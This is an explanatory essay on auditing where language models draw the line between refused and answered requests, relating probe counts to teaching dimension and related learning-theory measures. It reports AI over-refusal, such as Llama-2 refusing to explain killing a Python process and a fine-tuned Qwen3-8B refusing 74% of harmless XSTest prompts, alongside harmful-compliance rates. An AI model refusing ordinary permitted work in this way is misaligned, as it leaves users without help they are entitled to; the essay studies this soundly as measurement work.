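# Minimal Probe Sets for Auditing Where a Model Separates Harmful from Acceptable Requests

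## What an auditor can ask and what counts as an answer

Companies that offer language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for help poisoning someone, and to answer the rest. An audit of refusals tries to find the line between the two for a given model by sending it requests, called probes, and examining its responses. Probes cost money and take time, so auditors want to use few of them, and research on minimal probe sets studies how few are enough to locate the line. Learning theory, the part of computer science that studies how much data it takes to identify a rule, has addressed closely related problems since the 1980s. Its classic theorems are about rules that give every example a definite yes or no, and deciding what corresponds to such a rule in a language model takes some care.

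### The exchange

In each probe, the auditor writes a request and the model returns some text. A judge, either a person or a second language model, labels the text as a refusal or an answer. That label is all the auditor learns from the probe. The simplest assumption is that every probe opens a fresh conversation and the model stays the same throughout the audit. Companies do update their models, though, so an audit that runs for weeks may mix results from two versions.

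The price of a probe matters more when a company runs the model than when the auditor does. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on their own hardware and collected more than 7.1 million responses, or roughly 340,000 per model. An auditor who pays a company for each response, or who wants people to read the responses, has to work with far fewer.

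In late 2026, a few organisations can do more than send requests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as embedded assessors. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Most other auditors of a closed model can only send requests. Even METR (2026) ran its capability tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by sending requests through an API.

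### Reading the response

Some responses are hard to classify as refusals or answers because a model can decline half of a request, or attach a warning and then help anyway. Al Hasan and Biswas gave their judges three labels. A response is a refusal if the model declines, evades the prompt or states that it cannot help. It is safe compliance if the model goes along with the request and the content is benign, which includes correcting a harmful premise. It is unsafe compliance if the model produces or assists with something toxic or harmful.

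Two judge models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, labeled the same responses. Their estimates of how often each audited model refused benign requests had a correlation of 0.990, but the correlation was only 0.356 for how often each model produced unsafe content. One judge put the unsafe rate of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, a tenfold difference. The judges disagreed mostly on partial disclaimers, indirect help and answers that open with a safety warning.

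One author also read 50 cases in which the judges had disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts add up to 88, but the total could be at most 50 if the judges gave different labels in every case and the author chose from the same set of labels, so the check is hard to interpret.

These results favour a coarse label. Two judges can mostly agree on whether a model refused, but judgements of whether its answer did harm depend a good deal on the judge. Recording only "refused" or "answered" is therefore more consistent, but it treats a useless answer to a dangerous question the same as a useful one. The 0.990 agreement figure comes from benign requests, and agreement may be weaker on dangerous ones, where half-refusals are more likely.

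### The boundary and the policy

A model that always responds to the same request in the same way divides all possible requests into those it refuses and those it answers. This division is its refusal boundary. An operator can make a model nearly this consistent by turning off the randomness in how it picks words. Al Hasan and Biswas did this by setting the model to always choose the most likely next piece of text.

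Most people use models with the randomness left on, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The natural description is a refusal probability $B(x)$, the chance that the model refuses request $x$. The boundary then consists of the requests that the model refuses about half the time. One probe is nearly as informative as a hundred for a request far from the boundary, say at $B(x) = 0.99$, but it reveals very little about which side of the boundary a nearby request is on. Turning the randomness off only hides this difficulty, since the single response the model then gives may not be the kind it gives most often in ordinary use.

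None of this involves what the model *ought* to refuse. That is the job of the policy, the intended rule. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, write it as a function $T(x)$ that equals 1 if the model should refuse $x$ and 0 if it should answer. The policy belongs to a deployment more than to a model: in their example, a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may run on the same model and still need different rules about political content. (They use "refusal boundary" for the edge of the policy. The term is more useful for the line the model actually draws, which is the thing an auditor cannot look up.)

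A model can miss its policy in two directions. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the policy says to answer. Llama-2, asked how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program), replied that it could not give advice on harming "any living being, including a Python process". Harmful compliance is answering a request that the policy says to refuse. As average rates over some collection of requests,

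$$\text{over-refusal} = \mathbb{E}[B(x) \mid T(x)=0], \qquad \text{harmful compliance} = \mathbb{E}[1-B(x) \mid T(x)=1].$$

A refused request counts as "positive" and an answered one as "negative". This convention makes over-refusal a false positive and harmful compliance a false negative, and it matches the way learning theory labels examples.

An auditor has to measure both errors, because a low figure for one may come at the expense of the other. López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests. In one configuration its average rate of unsafe responses on three general tests of harmfulness dropped from 26.26% to 0.14%, which looks like a triumph until one reads that its refusals of safe requests in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. The errors can also occur together. Here are four of the models that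 Al Hasan and Biswas tested on OR-Bench, a larger collection made up mostly of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The right-hand column uses the narrower definition, which counts only answers with unsafe content. Airavata refuses two harmless requests in five and still produces unsafe content for more than one toxic request in ten. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. With so few models, there could still be a moderate correlation in either direction, but the table alone shows that a refusal rate is a poor measure of safety.

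### A running example

Real requests vary in endless ways, so it helps to have a toy case small enough to count. Suppose that eight yes/no features capture everything about a request that affects whether the model refuses it:

1. it names a dangerous agent;
2. it asks for actionable steps;
3. it concerns use on people;
4. it states a professional purpose;
5. it sets the matter in a story;
6. it is in a language other than English;
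7. it mentions a real place;
8. it runs to more than a hundred words.

The policy is to refuse a request when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and to answer otherwise. "What is sarin?" has only feature 1, so the model should answer. A question about how to fumigate a grain silo with phosphine has features 1 and 2 but not 3, because the target is beetles, so the model should answer that too. The eight features give $2^8 = 256$ combinations. Under the policy, the model should refuse the $2^5 = 32$ that include features 1, 2 and 3, and answer the other 224.

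The auditor does not know whether the model follows this policy, so they start with the set of refusal rules they consider possible. This set is the candidate class (learning theorists say concept class or hypothesis class). In the example, it contains every rule of the form "refuse when all of these features are present". Each of the eight features is either on a rule's list or off it, which makes 256 rules. There happen to be 256 feature combinations as well, so the two are easy to confuse. The rule with an empty list refuses everything, and the rule that lists all eight features refuses only the combination in which all eight are present.

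This class has no rule for a model that never refuses, one that refuses if *either* of two features is present, or one that makes exceptions, such as dropping its objection once the user claims to be a toxicologist. If the auditor allowed every way of sorting the 256 combinations, there would be $2^{256}$ rules, about $10^{77}$. Each probe would then show how the model treats only one combination, so the auditor would have to try all 256. Short tests are possible only because the auditor excludes most of these rules by assumption. The list of features is also an assumption. Llama-2's reply about the Python process suggests that it was reacting to the word "kill", which isn't on the list.

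In learning theory's standard form of this problem, a teacher holds one function from a known class, and a learner tries to identify it with as few questions as possible. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), a survey, notes that other fields call the same problem combinatorial search, test recognition or the guessing game. In a membership query, the learner picks an example and asks whether it belongs to the set that the unknown function marks as positive. For an auditor, that set is the refused requests, so each probe is a membership query. The theory usually measures the number of queries needed in the worst case. In *Quantum versus Classical Learnability*, for instance, the measure is the largest number of queries the learner ever makes, whichever function in the class is the true one. This measure does not include the learner's computing time.

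Probes match the theorist's queries imperfectly. In the theory, an honest teacher answers each query with one bit. An auditor gets a paragraph of text and a judge's opinion of it, and the same probe may produce a different paragraph next time. Theorists also study more powerful queries. *Resource-bounded Dimension in Computational Learning Theory* (2010) lists six kinds, including the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and is either told that it is right or given an example on which it fails. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a language model, so an auditor who suspects a proposed rule is wrong has to search for a counterexample, a request on which the model does something the rule does not predict.

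After each answer, the auditor eliminates the rules that disagree with it. The remaining rules form the version space, which *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) defines as the set of hypotheses consistent with the information revealed so far. In the example, the version space starts with 256 rules. Suppose the auditor sends "What is sarin?". If the model refuses, only two rules remain, the one that refuses everything and the one that refuses whenever a request names a dangerous agent. If the model answers, those two are eliminated and 254 remain. The same probe can eliminate almost all the rules or very few, and the auditor learns which only after sending it. Choosing each probe based on earlier answers can therefore work better than fixing the list in advance.

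### Three audit questions

How many probes an audit needs depends on its purpose. An auditor may want to know whether the model matches a known policy, where the model's boundary lies when no one has specified it, or how often the model errs.

Checking against a known policy is the most favourable case, because the auditor can aim. Suppose the model has in fact learned to refuse whenever features 1 and 2 are present and pays no attention to whether people are the target. The silo question exposes this at once: the policy says answer, the model refuses, and the audit has its counterexample. Confirming that the model *does* follow the policy takes more work, since the auditor must rule out 255 rivals, but at least knows in advance which rule is supposed to survive. (The smallest set of probes that does this is a teaching set, and a probe like the silo question is half of a pair whose other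 half differs only in feature 3.)

An auditor trying to find an unknown boundary starts without a particular rule to test. The operator may have published no rule, or one too vague to sort actual requests. The auditor's procedure has to work whichever of the 256 rules is the true one. In the worst case, it needs at least as many probes as checking a proposed rule, because any series of answers that identifies a rule from scratch would also confirm it for someone who had proposed it beforehand.

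Estimating how often the model errs is a different task, because the answer depends on which requests people send. The model that ignores feature 3 wrongly refuses 32 of the 224 combinations it should answer, or about 14%. That would be its over-refusal rate if every combination were equally common. The rate might be far higher on a website for pest controllers and close to zero on one that helps with homework, even though the model and its boundary are the same. Al Hasan and Biswas found this kind of variation in Llama-3-8B, which refused 2.80% of the benign prompts in BOLD (drawn from Wikipedia), 11.12% of those in OR-Bench and 17.08% of those in ToxiGen (statements about demographic groups).

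An auditor who wants to estimate a rate has to draw requests at random from the relevant traffic. Deliberately chosen probes are of little use for this unless the auditor corrects for how they were chosen. A more precise estimate requires more probes. OR-Bench contains many more benign prompts than toxic ones, so its margin of error is much smaller for over-refusal (±0.22 percentage points on Llama-3-8B) than for harmful compliance (±3.50 on DeepSeek-R1-7B).

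## Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

In the early 1990s, learning theorists worked out how few examples a teacher needs to teach a student a rule. Checking a model against a known policy takes the same number of probes.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, describe a teacher who knows one rule $c$ from a candidate class $C$, and a student who knows only the class. The teacher shows the student labelled examples, which for an auditor are requests marked "refused" or "answered". A set of examples is a teaching set for $c$ if $c$ is the only member of $C$ that agrees with all of them. Some rules need more examples than others, and the teaching dimension of the class is the number needed for the hardest one:

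$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min\{\,|T| : T \text{ is a teaching set for } c \text{ in } C\,\}.$$

Shinohara and Miyano came up with the same notion independently, as did Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues in *On Exact Specification by Examples* (1992). Anthony and colleagues call the size of a single rule's smallest teaching set its specification number.

To use a teaching set in an audit, the auditor takes the policy as $c$ and sends the model the requests without their labels. If every response matches its label and the model's rule is in the candidate class, the model follows the policy. If one response doesn't match, the auditor has a counterexample and can stop.

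Goldman and Kearns require the examples to teach the rule to any student who never adopts a rule that the examples contradict. This rules out codes agreed on beforehand. For example, if the teacher and student had agreed that the seventeenth request stands for the seventeenth rule, one example would be enough to identify any rule. The definition carries over to audits because an auditor is a student of this kind. Nobody with inside knowledge of the model has picked the probes, so the auditor can learn only from the responses.

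### A four-probe test

The policy in the running example lists features 1, 2 and 3 (dangerous agent, actionable steps, use on people) and is one of 256 candidate lists.

The first probe has the three relevant features and none of the other five. If the model refuses it, the model's list cannot include any of features 4 to 8, because a model with one of those on its list would have answered. That leaves the eight lists that can be made from the first three features. Each of the other probes drops one relevant feature.

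| Probe | Features present | Policy | Rules left if the model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to poison people with phosphine | 1, 2, 3 | refuse | 8 |
| How to put sunscreen on a child | 2, 3 | answer | 4 |
| Who has used phosphine against people | 1, 3 | answer | 2 |
| How to fumigate a silo with phosphine | 1, 2 | answer | 1 |

If the model answers the sunscreen question, feature 1 must be on its list, because any list drawn from features 2 and 3 alone would have made it refuse. The last two probes show in the same way that features 2 and 3 are on the list.

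The auditor needs at least four probes. A rival rule that lists only features 2 and 3 differs from the policy only on requests that have both features and lack feature 1, so the auditor has to send one of those to rule it out. Similarly, ruling out the rival that lists only 1 and 3 requires a request that has both but lacks feature 2, and ruling out the rival that lists only 1 and 2 requires a request that has both but lacks feature 3. No request fits two of these descriptions, so the auditor needs a separate probe for each of the three rivals, and the policy answers all three probes. A fourth rival lists features 1, 2, 3 and 4. It differs from the policy only on requests that the policy refuses, so ruling it out requires a fourth probe.

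Goldman and Kearns prove in general that when $r$ of the $n$ features are on the list, the smallest teaching set has $\min(r+1, n)$ examples. The rule that refuses everything has an empty list and needs one probe, a request with none of the eight features. Lists of seven or eight features need eight probes, so the teaching dimension of the class is 8.

Each of the three answered requests differs from the refused one in a single relevant feature, so the two form a minimal pair. The smallest test for this kind of rule is therefore three minimal pairs that share the refused request. People who write paired requests by hand usually do so because the pairs are easy to interpret, but here the pairs follow from the counting argument.

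The auditor has some freedom in wording the probes. The refused probe must have exactly features 1, 2 and 3, but each answered probe may have any combination of features 4 to 8, which gives 32 versions of each and 32,768 different four-probe tests. This helps because a realistic question about a silo may mention a place or a profession. However, adding these features means the pairs are no longer minimal and makes an unexpected refusal harder to explain. Other classes allow less freedom. Anthony and colleagues studied linearly separable rules, which add up a weight for each feature that is present and refuse when the total passes a threshold. They proved that within the class of all such rules, each rule has exactly one smallest teaching set, so anyone who knows the policy could work out every probe of the shortest test in advance.

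### Paying for a weaker assumption

The candidate class leaves out models that follow the policy except with self-described toxicologists. Such a model would pass the clean version of the test, because none of the four probes has to contain any of features 4 to 8.

Allowing exceptions again adds only one probe to the test, although it makes the class of rules more than 25 times as large. Suppose a rule may also require some features to be *absent*. Each feature is now required, forbidden or ignored, which gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ rules. They include the rule with the toxicologist exception, which refuses when features 1, 2 and 3 are present and feature 4 is not. Goldman and Kearns show that the smallest teaching set now has $\min(r+2, n+1)$ examples, which is five for the original policy. The extra probe is a second request that should be refused, with features 1, 2 and 3 and all of the other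 five. If a model refuses both this request and the one with only features 1, 2 and 3, its rule neither requires nor forbids any of the other five features.

Some auditors may prefer to score requests on scales, say from 0 to 19 for how dangerous the subject is and how detailed the instructions would be. The natural candidates are then boxes, where the model refuses every request that falls within a certain range on every scale. For boxes in $d$ dimensions, the teaching dimension is $2 + 2d$. Two refused probes are at opposite corners of the box, and next to each corner are $d$ answered probes, each one step outside the box in a different dimension. Two refused probes are necessary because with only one, the box containing just that point would also fit. The $2d$ answered probes are necessary because the box has $2d$ faces, and each probe can show that the box ends at only one of them. With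 two scales, six probes are enough, however finely the scales are divided.

A policy may also refuse for several separate reasons. Suppose it refuses when a request has every feature on any one of $k$ lists, and the lists contain $\ell$ features between them. Goldman and Kearns give a teaching set of at most $\ell + k$ examples, so a policy with one list of three features and one of two needs no more than seven probes. This works only if the student knows $k$, because the teacher can prove that a list exists by showing a request that triggers it, but cannot prove that there are no others. Similarly, an auditor can confirm both reasons for refusing with seven probes, but has to assume that the model doesn't have a third.

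A monotone decision list is a rule that checks features in a fixed order and acts on the first one it finds. It suits policies with priorities, such as "answer if it is fiction; otherwise refuse if it names a dangerous agent". For $n$ features, the teaching dimension is between $n$ and $2n-1$, because teaching the list takes one example per feature to show what it triggers and up to $n-1$ more to establish the order.

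### One hidden exception

The tests so far have been short because the candidate rules differ from one another on many requests. If the auditor also considers rules that differ on only a single request, the tests can become much longer.

The class made up of the policy and every rule that differs from it on exactly one of the 256 feature combinations has 257 members. Each variant represents a model with a single hidden exception. One such model behaves as intended except that it refuses short, harmless stories in Welsh that name a dangerous agent.

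To confirm the policy within this class, the auditor has to send all 256 requests. A probe on one combination distinguishes the policy only from the variant whose exception lies there, so skipping any combination leaves one variant that the auditor can't rule out. Goldman and Kearns point out that no class can be worse than this, because a teacher can always rule out each alternative with a separate example. That takes $|C| - 1$ examples, and this class requires all of them. It has 257 members and a teaching dimension of 256, while the class of feature lists has only one fewer member but a teaching dimension of 8.

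The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn, does not reflect this difference. It is the size of the largest set of requests on which the members of the class produce every possible pattern of refusals and answers. In the single-exception class, any one request has both patterns, since the policy treats it one way and a variant treats it the other. No pair of requests has all four, because that would take a rule that departs from the policy on both. The VC dimension is therefore 1. It governs how many random examples a learner needs to find a rule that is probably about right. In this class, an auditor who assumes the policy without sending any probes is wrong on at most one combination in 256, but needs 256 probes to prove that there is no exception.

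The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose a model has 256 numbered versions, each of which refuses a serial phrase that no other version refuses. Suppose also that each version's refusals on eight other requests spell out its number in binary. Together, the versions produce every possible pattern of refusals on those eight requests, so the VC dimension is 8. But a single probe with a version's serial phrase is enough to confirm that version, so the teaching dimension is 1.

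The single-exception class has another odd property. Take the policy itself out, and only the 256 variants remain. One probe now confirms any of them, because a variant is the only remaining rule that departs from the policy on its own special request. Removing one rule has reduced the teaching dimension from 256 to 1. (Removing a rule never lowers the VC dimension by more than 1.)

Goldman and Kearns prove a general version: if a class has a teaching dimension of at least $|C| - k$, removing some single rule leaves a class with a teaching dimension of at most $k$. Let $f$ be the rule that is hardest to teach. Each example in its smallest teaching set must eliminate at least one rival that no other example eliminates, or the teacher could leave it out. We pair each example with such a rival. To teach another rule $f'$ after removing $f$, the teacher first picks an example from the old set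 on which $f'$ and $f$ disagree. The rivals paired with the other examples all agree with $f$ on this one, so it eliminates them. At most $k-1$ other rules remain, and one further example can eliminate each, for a total of at most $k$ examples.

The theorem is less useful to an auditor than it looks, because the rule that must be removed is the policy, which the auditor hoped to confirm. An auditor who is certain that the model has an exception, and has been told where it is, can verify it with one probe, but an auditor who knows only that an exception exists must still search for it.

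Assuming that exceptions are broad does help. Suppose the model follows the policy except that it answers whenever one particular feature among features 4 to 8 is present. There are then five rivals, and one probe with all eight features eliminates them all. If an exception could instead apply to only one combination, and that could be any combination the policy refuses, ruling them all out would take 32 probes. Real requests vary in far more than eight ways, and an exception might depend on one exact phrase. No practical set of probes rules out every exception that narrow, so the auditor has to assume that exceptions are broad or settle for a statistical statement about how rare they are.

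### Finding a small set

There is a formula for feature lists and boxes, but an arbitrary collection of candidates, such as a dozen faults that an auditor has seen in earlier models, requires a search for a small teaching set. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest one is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem. The rivals are all the candidates except the policy, and each available request covers the rivals that treat it differently from the policy. A teaching set is a set of requests that together cover every rival.

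Here is a small case in the running example. The auditor considers six faulty models possible and has four requests ready:

- Request P has features 1, 2 and 3. It is the plain request for steps to poison people.
- Request Q has features 1, 2 and 5, and asks how to fumigate a silo as part of a story.
- Request R has features 1, 3 and 6, and asks in French who has used phosphine against people.
- Request S has features 1 and 2, and is the plain silo question.

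The policy refuses P and answers the others. A cross marks each request on which the faulty model does something else.

| The faulty model refuses when a request ... | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names a dangerous agent and asks for steps | | × | | × |
| names a dangerous agent and concerns people | | | × | |
| is a story | × | × | | |
| is a story that names a dangerous agent | × | × | | |
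| is not in English | × | | × | |
| is not in English and names a dangerous agent | × | | × | |

The greedy algorithm always picks the request that covers the most rivals not yet covered. It picks P first because P covers four rivals, more than any other request. No single request covers both of the remaining rivals, the first two, so the algorithm adds Q (or S) for one and R for the other, making three probes. Two would have been enough, because Q and R together cover all six rivals, including the four that P covers.

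Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, so every known method can take impossibly long on large tables. Shinohara and Miyano proved this too, and Goldman and Kearns note that it remains true even if no request is refused by more than three candidates. The greedy algorithm is fast, and Chvátal proved that its answer is never larger than the minimum by more than a logarithmic factor, which is about 6.5 for 255 rivals in the usual form of the bound. The algorithm often does much better. Given all 256 feature lists and all 256 possible requests, it starts with the request that has exactly features 1, 2 and 3, which cuts the rivals from 255 to 7. The next three picks cut them to 3, 1 and 0, so it finds the four-probe test.

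The list of known faults is usually a greater weakness than the computer time. Both Q and R are requests that the policy *answers*, so a model that never refuses anything would pass the two-probe test. The test misses this model because the table has no row for it. An auditor who relies on a list of known faults tests only for those faults, and a shorter list gives a shorter and weaker test.

### Students who guess

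Theorists were annoyed that classes as simple as the single-exception class could have the largest possible teaching dimension. Several responded by changing their assumptions about the student. They let the student guess before only one rule is left, as long as the teacher can predict the guess.

*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) explains one such scheme, recursive teaching, in terms of layers. The rules with the smallest teaching sets form the first layer and are removed from the class. Some of the remaining rules then have smaller teaching sets, because they have fewer rivals. The remaining rules with the smallest teaching sets form the second layer, and the process repeats until the class is empty. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used in this process. Among the rules that fit the examples, a student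 who knows the layers picks the one removed last.

Their example is a class with one rule that marks nothing as positive and $n$ rules that each mark a single item. It has the same structure as the single-exception class. Its ordinary teaching dimension is $n$, and its recursive teaching dimension is 1. In the audit version, the first layer contains the 256 variants, each taught with one example. Once these are removed, only the policy remains, so its teaching set is empty.

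Taken literally, this means an auditor can confirm that a model has no hidden exception without sending any probes. That makes sense for a student whose teacher knows the rule, because the teacher would have pointed out any exception, so the teacher's silence is evidence that there is none. An auditor has no such teacher, and one who concludes from zero probes that the model has no exception is assuming that models without exceptions are much more likely.

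That assumption may be reasonable, but it should be stated as a probability. Suppose the auditor gives a 1% chance that the model has a single exception, equally likely to be on any of the 256 combinations. The auditor is 99% sure of the policy before any probes and about 99.5% sure after 128 probes without a surprise, so almost all of the confidence after the short test comes from the starting assumption.

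*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes preference-based teaching, in which the student guesses using a ranking of the rules in the class. A set of examples teaches a rule if that rule fits the examples and ranks above every other rule that fits. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule under the best possible ranking. For finite classes, it equals the recursive teaching dimension.

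The running example shows that a ranking can hide a model's errors. If the student prefers longer lists, one example teaches any rule: a refused request that has exactly the features on the list. For the policy, that is the plain poisoning request. Every list drawn from features 1, 2 and 3 fits this refusal, and the student picks the longest. This cuts the test from four probes to one, but the test no longer checks for over-refusal, so a model that refuses every request passes. If the student instead prefers shorter lists, three answered probes suffice. A model that refuses only requests with all eight features then passes, though it complies with 31 of the 32 combinations it should refuse.

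An auditor can therefore use these smaller numbers only if they believe the higher-ranked models are much more likely, since a ranking based on a 51-to-49 preference would produce wrong conclusions almost half the time. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also remark in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that recursive teaching tailors the order of the rules to the class. Theorists pick whichever order gives the smallest teaching sets, but an auditor's beliefs about which faults are common come from experience with models, and there's no reason for them to match that order.

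Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked how far this can go before it amounts to cheating. They used a criterion that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. The examples must be labelled correctly, and a student who has identified the right rule must keep it when shown further examples that agree with it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call the scheme that meets this criterion with the fewest examples no-clash teaching. Its only requirement is that no two rules fit each other's teaching sets. They prove that teaching sets meet this condition exactly when they work for some student who satisfies the criterion.

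Their illustration can be restated with four requests, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a ring. Each of the four candidate models refuses two neighbouring requests: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 1. Ordinary teaching needs two examples to identify each model. No-clash teaching needs only one, the first request of each pair as listed. If the teacher shows that the model refuses request 1, two candidates fit, "1 and 2" and "4 and 1". The student picks "1 and 2" because the teacher would have shown request 4 for the other.

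In this case, no belief about which models are likelier can replace the teacher. The student would have to prefer "1 and 2" to "4 and 1", "4 and 1" to "3 and 4", "3 and 4" to "2 and 3", and "2 and 3" to "1 and 2". No assignment of probabilities can produce these preferences, because they form a cycle. The preference-based teaching dimension of the class is therefore still 2. An auditor who sends request 1 and sees a refusal has two candidates left and needs a second probe.

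### How small the sets can get

Much of the later theory concerns how these cooperative measures relate to the VC dimension $d$. Kuhlmann proved that any class with $d = 1$ also has recursive teaching dimension 1, as the single-exception class does. For larger $d$, Moran and colleagues proved an upper bound of order $d\,2^d \log\log|C|$, where the older bound was $\log|C|$. Hu, Wu, Li and Wang improved it in 2017 to order $d^2$, which does not depend on the number of rules. Simon and Zilles conjecture that the best bound is proportional to $d$. It cannot be exactly $d$, because Kuhlmann found classes whose recursive teaching dimension is at least $\tfrac{3}{2}d$.

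No-clash teaching might need fewer examples. Nobody has found a class whose no-clash dimension exceeds its VC dimension, but Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, still list the question of whether one exists as open. They settled it for one family of classes, built from networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Each rule in these classes marks one point of the network and its neighbours, and two examples per rule are always enough. Deciding whether one example per rule is enough is NP-complete even for this family.

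The proofs of the general bounds all use a greedy procedure. At each step, it picks the $k$ requests, and the labels for them, that leave the fewest candidate rules (but at least one), and it stops when a single rule remains. The labeled requests it picked are a teaching set for that rule. The procedure is easy to confuse with greedy set cover, but in set cover the auditor fixes a rule first and then looks for a short test of it. The proofs use the procedure to show that every class contains at least one rule that is easy to teach. This is enough to bound the recursive teaching dimension, since the same argument applies again after each removal.

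With $k = 1$, choosing the rarer label at each step at least halves the number of candidates, so the teaching set never has more than about $\log_2|C|$ examples. In *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) constructed classes of rectangles, with a VC dimension of at most 4, on which this greedy procedure needs a number of examples proportional to $\log|C|$. For $k$ from 2 up to a small fraction of $d$, they proved a lower bound that grows with $\log\log|C|$. A sharper analysis of the procedure with small $k$ therefore can't prove the conjecture. These results don't refute the conjecture, because the classes contain rules with small teaching sets that the procedure doesn't find.

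These results bear only indirectly on audits. A class may contain a rule that two probes would confirm, but auditors don't get to choose the policy they test. The constructions do show that picking the most informative probe at every step can produce a far longer test than necessary, even in a class as simple as rectangles.

### Students with a known learning algorithm

In the schemes above, the theorist invents the student's preferences, but real learning algorithms have preferences too. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) worked out how many examples it takes to teach algorithms that people use in practice.

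They begin with thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The numbers can be read as scores for how dangerous a request is, with a model that refuses everything from some score upwards. There are eleven such rules, including the one that never refuses. To teach "refuse from 9 upwards", the teacher shows that the model answers an 8 and refuses a 9. The two extreme rules need one example each and all the others need two. But if the scores can be any real number, no finite set of examples is enough, because there is always more than one threshold between the highest answered score and the lowest refused one.

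A support vector machine avoids this problem because it places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin to the nearest examples on either side. To teach it the threshold $\theta$, the teacher supplies one example at $\theta - \varepsilon$ and one at $\theta + \varepsilon$, and the algorithm places the boundary at the midpoint. Liu and Zhu show that two examples are enough to teach the decision boundary of a support vector machine or logistic regression, however many features there are, and that one is enough if the boundary must pass through the origin. Teaching the exact parameters can take more examples. For a support vector machine whose boundary passes through the origin, the number is $\lceil \lambda \lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 \rceil$, where $\theta^*$ is the vector of target parameters and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the algorithm penalizes large ones.

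The numbers are very small because the learning algorithm determines whatever the examples leave open. An auditor's probes do not train the model, whose boundary already exists and need not lie midway between any two requests. This matters little on a single scale, where one answered probe and one refused probe confine the threshold to the interval between them, and the auditor can make that interval as narrow as the scoring allows. With a thousand features, the auditor learns from the same two probes that the boundary passes somewhere between them, but learns almost nothing about its direction.

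## Checking a known policy and discovering an unknown boundary

Writing a teaching set requires knowing the rule it teaches. The helpful teacher whom Goldman and Kearns studied knows that rule, as does an auditor checking a model against a policy. But an auditor looking for an unknown boundary has no rule to build the test around. Depending on the candidate class, discovering the boundary may take no more probes than checking a policy, or hundreds of times as many.

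### What a pass and a failure prove

Suppose the auditor has a policy and sends the four probes that single it out among the 256 feature lists. If the model passes, it follows the policy, provided that its rule is in the candidate class, it would give the same answers again, and the labels are right.

More probing is an impractical way to establish that the rule is in the class. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (Goschin, 2012) shows that the number of examples needed to prove that a rule belongs to a class, plus the size of the rule's smallest teaching set, is at least the number of possible requests. This is because the two sets of examples together would identify the rule among all conceivable rules, which takes every request. For the policy in the running example, proving membership therefore takes at least 252 probes. It actually takes all 256, because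 changing the policy's verdict on any one combination gives a rule that is not a feature list.

An auditor therefore has to get this assumption from somewhere else, such as knowledge of how the company trained the model. One request can be enough to refute it, though. A model that follows any feature list refuses the request that has all eight features, so a model that answers that request does not follow a feature list.

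A pass is weaker evidence when a model's answers are unstable. A model that refuses the silo question 30% of the time and otherwise follows the policy will pass the four-probe test in 70% of runs. Wrong labels can mislead the auditor more. If the auditor misreads the policy and expects a refusal to the silo question, a model that follows the policy will fail, and the model that ignores whether people are the target will pass.

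A failure requires fewer assumptions, because one correctly labelled counterexample shows that the model departs from the policy, whatever class its rule belongs to. How much more the auditor learns depends on luck. If the model refuses the poisoning request and the sunscreen question and answers the other two, only the list with features 2 and 3 fits, so the auditor has found the model's rule by accident. If the model instead answers the poisoning request, its list must include at least one of features 4 to 8, which leaves 248 candidates. The other three probes can't narrow these down, because they have none of those five features and all 248 candidates would answer them.

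### What discovery costs

An auditor might have 1,023 requests, ordered from mildest to most severe, and a model that refuses every request from some point onwards. The boundary has 1,024 possible positions, one before each request and one after the last for a model that never refuses. To confirm that refusals start at request 700, the auditor checks that the model answers request 699 and refuses request 700.

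To find an unknown cut, the auditor sends request 512, keeps the half of the ladder that must contain the cut, and repeats. This takes ten probes, since halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. No method can guarantee fewer, because nine yes-or-no answers have only $2^9 = 512$ possible combinations, and each combination can identify only one cut. On a ladder with about a million rungs, confirming a known cut would still take two probes, and finding an unknown one would take 20.

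If the confirmation test fails because the model also refuses request 699, 699 possible cuts remain. Searching them takes ten more probes in the worst case, as many as a full search without the test. An auditor who expects the cut to have moved only slightly can use fewer probes by stepping outwards from 700 in jumps of 1, 2, 4 and so on.

In the running example, discovery takes eight probes, each made by removing a different feature from the request that has all eight. The model answers the probe without feature $i$ exactly when feature $i$ is on its list, so the eight responses reveal the full list. A model that follows the policy answers the three probes that lack feature 1, 2 or 3 and refuses the other five.

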